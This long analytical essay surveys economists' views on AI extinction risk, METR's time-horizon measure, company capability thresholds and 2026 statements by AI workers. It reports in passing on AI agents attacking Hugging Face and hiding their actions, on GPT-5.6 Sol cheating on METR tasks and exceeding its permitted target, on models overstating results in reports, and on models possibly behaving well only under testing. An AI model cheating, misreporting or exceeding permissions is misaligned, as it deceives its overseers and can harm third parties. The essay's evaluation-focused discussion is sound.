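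Smith answers that experts keep underestimating AI in their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2034. AI had done so by April 2025. This is good evidence that AI's knowledge of biology has grown faster than forecasters expected, but weaker evidence about pandemics, because an attacker would need more than knowledge. Smith told Shapira that he was not an expert on biology, and that he would lower his estimate if somebody showed him that such a disease will always be very hard to make.

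Smith also reported that Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction risk, once expected AI's greatest benefits and dangers to arrive together but now expects the dangers first. The report is second-hand, but the order matters a great deal in Jones's models. Five years with a 1% yearly risk of extinction add up to a 4.9% risk. At curvature 2, that is the highest risk his model allows for an AI that brings 10% growth, and if the dangers come first, people would face it before the growth began.

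### Bryan Caplan

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, likes to bet on his opinions. In January 2017 Caplan (2017) called Yudkowsky's fear of extinction "fanciful" and bet against it, paying him $100 up front. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet is weaker evidence of Caplan's view than it seems, because he was in effect lending $100 at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he would otherwise have put the money into something safe that earned 2%, the bet leaves him better off in every future in which he is alive to collect, and in the others his savings would be worthless anyway. He could sensibly have offered these terms even if he had thought the chance of extinction was 50%, so his word "fanciful" is better evidence of his view.

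Caplan's 2023 bet was a much clearer test. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet $500, in *AI Bet!*, that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, took the other side. Caplan reasoned from past technologies, at least 95% of which he thought had been greatly oversold. The enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria".

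Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C that year and a B three years later. He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. He then gave GPT-4 a new exam, in case the first result was luck or his answers had been in the training data. It got another A, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023).

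Starting from a base rate is reasonable, as long as new evidence can change the estimate. Suppose 5% of heavily promoted technologies deliver what they promise, and a technology that delivers is 20 times as likely as one that doesn't to go from a D to an A in three months. Seeing that improvement raises the chance that this one delivers from 5% to about 51%. A commenter on the original bet pointed out that a forecaster who always answers "no" will be right about 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

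Caplan's admission was about what AI can do, not about the risk of extinction. An A in economics is no evidence that an AI would try to hurt anyone, and it isn't strong evidence about AI's effect on the economy, since taking exams isn't what companies pay people to do. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, about a separate bet that runs to the end of 2044, Caplan compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. By June 2026 he had made a second bet against the end of the world, with Greg Colburn, which he described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

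### Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson

Cowen, also at George Mason, wrote on his blog in March 2023 that nobody could foresee where AI would lead. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and wanted development to go ahead. He announced no change of view in his 2026 statements. According to *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias 2026), in September he was challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias answered that such people had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares, and that it had paid off well.

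That answer exposes a weakness in the challenge. Suppose two investors both expect AI companies to triple in value over the next five years, but one also expects a 20% chance of extinction after that. Both should buy the same shares now, so you can't tell from their portfolios which one is worried. The bond market has a similar problem, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Cowen's challenge is fairer to someone like Smith, who fears disasters that would leave survivors and could move share prices.

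Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, returned to the subject in an April 2023 essay in *Quillette*. He still thought a sudden takeover required too many unlikely things to happen together. One AI would have to improve itself enormously while its rivals did not, its owners would have to fail to notice, and its aims would have to become hostile. He suspected that much of the fear was a dislike of change, since he expected our distant descendants to have strange values whether or not they were machines.

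He did propose, as a precaution, that the owner of an AI that caused harm should pay extra damages, which would multiply with each warning sign involved, such as self-improvement or deceiving its owner. For example, if every sign doubled the payment, $10 million of harm by an AI that showed three signs would cost its owner $80 million. Companies would then have a reason to prevent small losses of control, although no payment could compensate anyone for extinction.

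Caplan, Cowen and Hanson have been colleagues for many years, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent opinions, but their reasons differed. Caplan relied on the record of past technologies and Cowen on the limits of forecasting, while Hanson had spent years studying the argument about self-improvement.

### Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek

Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, became the best-known sceptic about AI's economic benefits with a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, by value, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of each by about 14%, productivity across the economy rises by roughly 0.66% over the decade.

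The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate depends on what AI can do. If AI could affect 60% of tasks, and firms used it for most of those and saved much more on each, the same method would give a gain many times as large. The estimate also doesn't measure whether people can control AI.

Acemoglu has worried about AI's harms even though he estimates its benefits to be low. In his view, a company can replace a worker with a machine that is barely cheaper, so the worker loses a job and society gains almost nothing. By July 2026 he was saying that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption (Lichtenberg, *We are driving in the fog*, 2026). He described the pursuit of AGI as in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" (quoted in Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

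He had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence nine months earlier, so he was prepared to support a drastic measure. But the reasons he published in 2026 are about work and who benefits from AI, and his signatures are not enough to show that he came to fear extinction.

Korinek, of the University of Virginia, changed his views less. In December 2023 he set out three scenarios in the International Monetary Fund's magazine: AGI within five years, AGI within 20 years, and AI that turned out much like earlier technologies. In July 2026 he said that steam, electricity and computers had given societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years". He was by then on leave at Anthropic, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The job gives him a closer view of the technology and a possible conflict of interest, though he took AGI seriously before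 he went there.

### The statement "We Must Act Now"

Korinek made that remark as an organiser of a statement published on 13 July 2026. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, describes the statement as a warning about jobs and the economy. The other organisers were the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI systems.

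The four-sentence statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The change could bring risks, "including large-scale job displacement", and benefits such as much higher living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders should study the economics now and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" so that AI complements people.

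It does not mention extinction, loss of control or misuse. The word "including" leaves room for other dangers, but the signers named only the loss of jobs. They wrote about what "may" or "could" happen, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who thinks it has a one in ten chance of ever arriving could both accept the wording.

More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed at the launch, and two days later Axios counted nearly 2,000 signatories. The Decoder lists Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Cowen, Bengio and some executives of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. Bengio had spent three years warning about extinction, but in his accompanying comment, quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he kept to economics and warned about leaving most citizens behind.

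John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be steering AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. He was right that the statement doesn't say what governments should do. It asks only for better information and for preparation, not for a slowdown. Its organisers admitted their uncertainty. "We are driving in the fog," said Cunningham, though *Fortune* credited the line to Korinek.

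Cochrane's comparison with steam works better for job losses than for an accident that causes extinction. Governments that wait can still pay benefits and change taxes after many people lose their jobs, but they can't correct a policy after extinction. The statement left out that danger, so its signers and Cochrane never had to argue about it.

### What polls ask economists

A month before the statement, *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In a sample this small, one answer shifts the result by about six percentage points. The statement's warning about displacement is consistent with no net change, because many workers would be displaced if an economy lost ten million jobs and created ten million others.

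Economists also disagree about how to measure AI's effect on jobs. Lichtenberg describes five measures of how "exposed" each occupation is to AI, some based on how workers use it and others on what it could do in theory. The measures differ most for the occupations that people worry about most, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Brynjolfsson's data show employment falling by more than 4% a year among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while the job market as a whole looks stable.

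The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls panels of prominent economists. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon published on 25 September, begins with the public alarm about p(doom) after the resignation at Anthropic. Weldon does not say whether to take that scenario seriously, and notes that cynics see it as a sales pitch before the companies list their shares. He then turns to the danger that investors have overvalued AI. He cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment in the United States will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, which is within the range of earlier investment booms. The economists were asked how worrying this is.

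Neither the question about share prices nor the Chicago poll's earlier question about AI and interest rates can show what economists think about extinction, though both are sensible questions for experts on finance. An economist who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at zero could give the same answer about share prices. AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers for a probability of extinction in its surveys, but these polls of economists produced no comparable figures.

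### Possible reasons for economists' lower alarm

The belief that economists are calmer than technologists therefore rests mostly on what prominent economists have written and signed. If they are calmer, it is probably partly because they tend to reason from past technologies. Caplan and Cochrane do this, but so do the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

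Smith told Shapira, however, that new technologies tend to be most dangerous in their early decades. Industrial technology made possible a war that killed more than 60 million people, and the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed to cut their stockpiles. But societies survived and eventually adjusted in both cases, so the same history can support either calm or concern.

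Economists also look for bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a new medicine instantly, but the remaining 10%, such as clinical trials, takes as long as before. The project becomes only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI is. The same reasoning applies to AI that improves AI, which is the missing premise in Good's 1965 argument. By November 2026 economists were testing it. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each further step cost more research money than the last. They concluded that new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

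This is a substantial argument against an intelligence explosion, although Smith also cites METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. It is a weaker argument against catastrophe in general. Economic growth needs thousands of things to go right together, so one slow step can hold it back, but a disaster may need only one important thing to fail. The pandemic Smith describes would not require an intelligence explosion. Attackers also face bottlenecks, such as equipment and skill, but biologists can judge better than economists how far AI removes them.

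Confidence in gradual adjustment may also matter. Companies usually take years to adopt a technology, which gives workers and governments time to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that companies adopted computers slowly partly because they had to hire specialists, whereas an AGI could install itself and train the staff, leaving less time to respond. It also says that regulation could delay AGI's adoption by years. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents, which were still in testing.

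Finally, many economists may not have studied the technical argument closely. Caplan's case in the exam bet was about hype and Acemoglu's estimate was about costs, and neither dealt with whether people could correct a machine that pursued the wrong goal. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economics and technology, came close to defending this approach as a principle in July 2026. In *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he argued that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario of the future as absurd if one of its premises is plainly absurd, and he found the economics of the *AI 2040* scenario unconvincing. That is a fair reason to distrust the scenario's policy advice, but the AI it describes could still be hard to control even if its growth forecast is impossibly fast.

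Hanson knows the technical argument as well as almost anyone and remained unpersuaded, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Smith's case is odder, because he said he had focused too much on the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, which he found unconvincing, and so failed to think about what people might do with a less powerful AI that obeyed them.

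## From 2020: tests of how close AI is to dangerous capabilities

Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. In a 2020 article, he listed four abilities that AI still lacked and whose arrival would show that superintelligence was getting close. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of toxic air by collapsing before it became deadly to people. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, an online critique, reprints the article in full.

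| Etzioni's canary | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Holding a real conversation on a rich topic | Collapsed |
| Driving as well as a person | Partly. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen |
| Doing a doctor's job | Partly. AI reads scans and diagnoses written cases well, but no system does the whole job |
| Working out for itself what to learn and how | Partly. AI agents design and run experiments, usually towards a goal that people have set |

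The first of Etzioni's warning signs appeared in less than three years. He had told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa could not help. ChatGPT could handle questions like that by the end of 2022.

Etzioni expected that after a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on red lines before human-level AI arrived. His critic replied that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would need so much general intelligence that human-level AI would soon follow, while the preparations might take many years. This repeated the dispute of 2016, and the critic has the stronger argument, because Etzioni didn't estimate how much warning the canaries would give or how long the preparations would take.

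### A method for choosing warning signs

Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method:

1. Ask experts what AI would have to learn before some important event could happen.
2. Draw a map of which of these abilities depend on which others.
3. Watch the abilities that many others depend on.

They tried it on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically useful tasks. From interviews with 25 experts, they listed more than 30 things AI could not yet do well. They then used their map to identify three possible canaries.

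One was the ability to use abstract placeholders, as in the rule "repeat x, whatever x is". Gary Marcus's small network failed to repeat odd numbers because it lacked this ability. Another was reasoning about things nobody can see directly, such as another person's intentions. Today's models do both well enough to write long proofs, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did both well enough to hide their actions from researchers.

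The last canary, flexible memory, is the ability to store knowledge, update it and use it in new situations. Cremer and Whittlestone thought it would make continual learning possible, which is how a new employee gets better at a job over several months. AI agents can keep notes and look things up, but the underlying model usually stops learning when its training ends. AI has progressed on a related item in their list, learning efficiently from little data. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, as calling GPT-6 Astra a "step change" in how efficiently it learns new environments. OpenAI chose the quotation for its own announcement, so it may not represent wider opinion.

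The method doesn't specify how to judge whether a model has reached a milestone, so two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether its memory is "flexible". Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and called it far from definitive. They warned that one breakthrough might lead to the next too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a list of the most important missing abilities could help developers decide what to build next.

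### METR's time horizon

Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of AI progress called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

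GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted when METR published the result. Those two points are enough to reconstruct its curve approximately:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (task length in minutes / 137)^0.81]

The formula gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour and a 27% chance of completing one that takes eight hours. If the curve held for very short tasks too, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

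The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

An AI with a horizon of one hour would need about 7.3 doublings to reach 160 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. That would take about 51 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 29 months if it doubles every four.

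The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months by November 2026.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
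| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or more than 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

Even people who study these figures for a living have underestimated them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she already thought that was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

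Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, which explains its strange entry. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it left them out, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

### What the time horizon leaves out

A horizon of a work week doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for a week, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR timed also knew as little about the background as a new contractor would. AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Their scores also drop substantially when people judge the whole result, since a program can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised to maintain. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the chart as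 if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the workforce. METR itself rejects that conclusion.

The 50% success rate can also be misleading. An AI that fails half the time cannot necessarily succeed by trying again. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so trying again would help only with the rest. An attacker, however, may be able to choose among many targets and need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one break-in. The 50% horizon may therefore understate this kind of danger.

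METR also had too few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set took people 16 hours or more, and METR had to estimate the human time for some long tasks. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in February that the best models were already close to the limit of what even an enlarged task set could measure.

Two independent re-analyses examined the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't show that AI is improving at a constant rate.

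The other re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that errors in the human times could make a model's horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that large would matter for judging what a model can do today. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the error would move the 160-hour date by about five months.

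METR tried to fix some of these problems in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new results for public models on longer tasks and on some that require judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

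These failures are relevant to Etzioni's last canary because designing a good test requires deciding what is worth finding out. Companies train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because it may take years to tell whether the choice was good.

METR's chart can also miss the most capable systems. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that 17 of the 25 researchers they interviewed in 2025 expected companies to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Four mentioned tracking progress by the length of tasks AI can complete, from one or two hours at the time to research projects of 40 hours or more. GPT-6 Astra has reached about 40 hours on METR's tasks, but these are tidier than research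 projects.

### Company thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies still have to decide what to do when time horizons get long, so several have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. A threshold might concern biological weapons, hacking or automating AI research. Automating AI research matters because it could start the loop of recursive self-improvement that Good described, and shorten the time available to deal with every other danger.

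OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, set two levels for AI's ability to improve itself. AI would reach the lower level if it helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It would reach the higher level if it could do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI said it would halt development at the higher level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

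Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it changed substantially in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of abandoning its promise to pause unsafe development and removing important tripwires for self-improvement. The institute is campaigning against Anthropic, but the change it describes is a loss for anyone who had relied on the policy to stop the company.

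The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that automation caused the increase rather than, for example, more computing power.

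An earlier version of the policy also had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. A company could test for that before the AI had affected the pace of research. A change in the speed of progress is harder to detect in time, because it takes months of results to tell a faster trend from a few good releases. The policy therefore counts expected acceleration too, but this makes the decision depend on a forecast by the company whose plans it would affect.

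In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

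In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. But if a company's own evaluators can't tell whether its models have crossed the threshold, governments won't get a clear signal to act.

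### Three measures of automated research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it will be too high if those models tend to overrate Claude's contribution.

METR instead estimated how fast one company was improving its models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be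 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure was only 1.4 when all developers' models were included.

If progress is twice as fast and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold could therefore depend on whether the policy requires AI to cause most of the doubling or all of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

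In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI ran a narrower test, asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had been exposed to the human method. The test is hard to repeat because each new model may have encountered that method in training.

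| Organisation | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How much of the work does AI lead? | 26% |
| METR | How much faster are the models improving? | About 2 times |
| Epoch AI | Can AI match a recent human invention? | No, 2% and 15% of the gain |

These results are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The work would take 74% as long as before, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To reach METR's figure, AI must also speed up the work that people lead, or something other than AI must contribute. A laboratory can run twice as fast with assistants who write code and manage experiments very well, even if they rarely have an important new idea.

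The amount of code AI writes is a poorer guide than any of these three. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code as a few years earlier. This doesn't mean they were making eight times as much progress. If a researcher spends half their time coding and the other half on work AI can't speed up, even instant coding can only double the amount of research they do.

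Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, it should also limit how much code gets written. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing. Kwa believes the figures could imply a substantial gain for researchers, but others at METR disagree.

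The three measures also do not show whether the loop will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That can be true for a while despite the rising research costs that Garicano and Imas found, if companies add computing power and AI labour faster than the steps get harder.

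### The AGI score and the AI Safety Clock

Other researchers have tried to summarise AI progress in one number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Its many co-authors included Bengio and Marcus, who disagree about much else. The paper's score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

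The score gives all ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, but no experiment shows that vision and mathematics matter equally. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. If mathematics counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, its score would rise to 67%. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% instead, the score would fall to 44%.

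Adding up the scores also hides bottlenecks. An AI with full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90%, even though it would forget every conversation. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than the total. For example, GPT-5's zero for storing new memories supports Cremer and Whittlestone's choice of flexible memory as something to watch.

The AI Safety Clock's single number has an even weaker basis. IMD, a Swiss business school, launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, where midnight represents uncontrolled AGI. A year later it stood at 20 minutes. IMD's team follows news about how capable and autonomous AI is becoming, how connected it is to the physical world and what regulators are doing, then uses its own judgement to decide how far to move the hand.

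The clock's hand moved nine minutes in its first year, and at that pace it would reach midnight around the end of 2027, but IMD has not shown that nine minutes represents any particular increase in risk. A different team could read the same news and set the clock at 10 or 40 minutes to midnight, and no later event short of catastrophe would show which team was right. The clock can show that IMD's team has become more worried, much as repeated statements by one expert would.

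### Ability, danger and alignment

Etzioni's canaries and the AGI score measure general ability. Company thresholds and the three measures of automated research concern a specific danger. The time horizon falls in between because its tasks mainly require skills used in AI research and hacking. The clock expresses an opinion as a number. Most of these newer measures could give an earlier warning than Nordhaus's tests because they measure AI systems directly, while his tests used economic statistics to detect the effects of AI.

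Of the three factors, these tests mostly provide evidence about arrival. They don't measure whether an AI is aligned, so an obedient model and a treacherous one could have the same time horizon and the same AGI score. METR produced the most informative result about alignment by accident, when it couldn't score GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept cheating.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a more direct test. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, and discussions of control have mostly lacked this kind of evidence. But even 300 independent trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%, which is high for a system that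 people use millions of times a day. A capable model might also recognise this kind of test and behave well only while it lasts, as Bostrom warned.

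## 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies and the replies

At the start of 2026, some of the people best known for expecting superintelligence soon had moved their dates later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published the previous April, described a scenario in which AI takes over all programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median date of late 2029 for AI taking over programming, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) restates these dates and counts programming as taken over when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

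Their views had changed less than the scenario's title suggests. In 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were already somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027 would become about 51, which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. By April they had moved their programming dates earlier again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected.

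In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were now driving many political decisions, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. He blamed this shift partly on people who had demanded extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

Amodei also rejected the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has one narrow goal, whereas today's models learn a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. Amodei still thought a model could become destructive in ways nobody had predicted. It might, for example, conclude that it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat every other player. He called humanity's odds "good", and thought much stronger government action should wait for "stronger evidence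 of imminent, concrete danger".

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan depends on a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify, with companies sharing everything except the models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month.

On 28 July, two weeks after the economists' statement "We Must Act Now", employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI research. One tool might let each country check that another was not secretly training a very large model.

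Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so the signers wanted outside help.

A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers:

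| Employer | Signers on 28 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. Only 13 people had signed "A Right to Warn" two years earlier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee who gave his name then, also signed the 2026 statement. Employees had evidently become much more willing to speak, but they also had much less to fear because leaders at their companies agreed with them. Amodei signed the new statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

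Some of the signatories who study AI risk had gone to work for the AI companies. Joseph Carlsmith, who had estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in 2021, signed as an employee of Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball could sign without changing his mind because this statement asked for research into how to slow down, not a prohibition.

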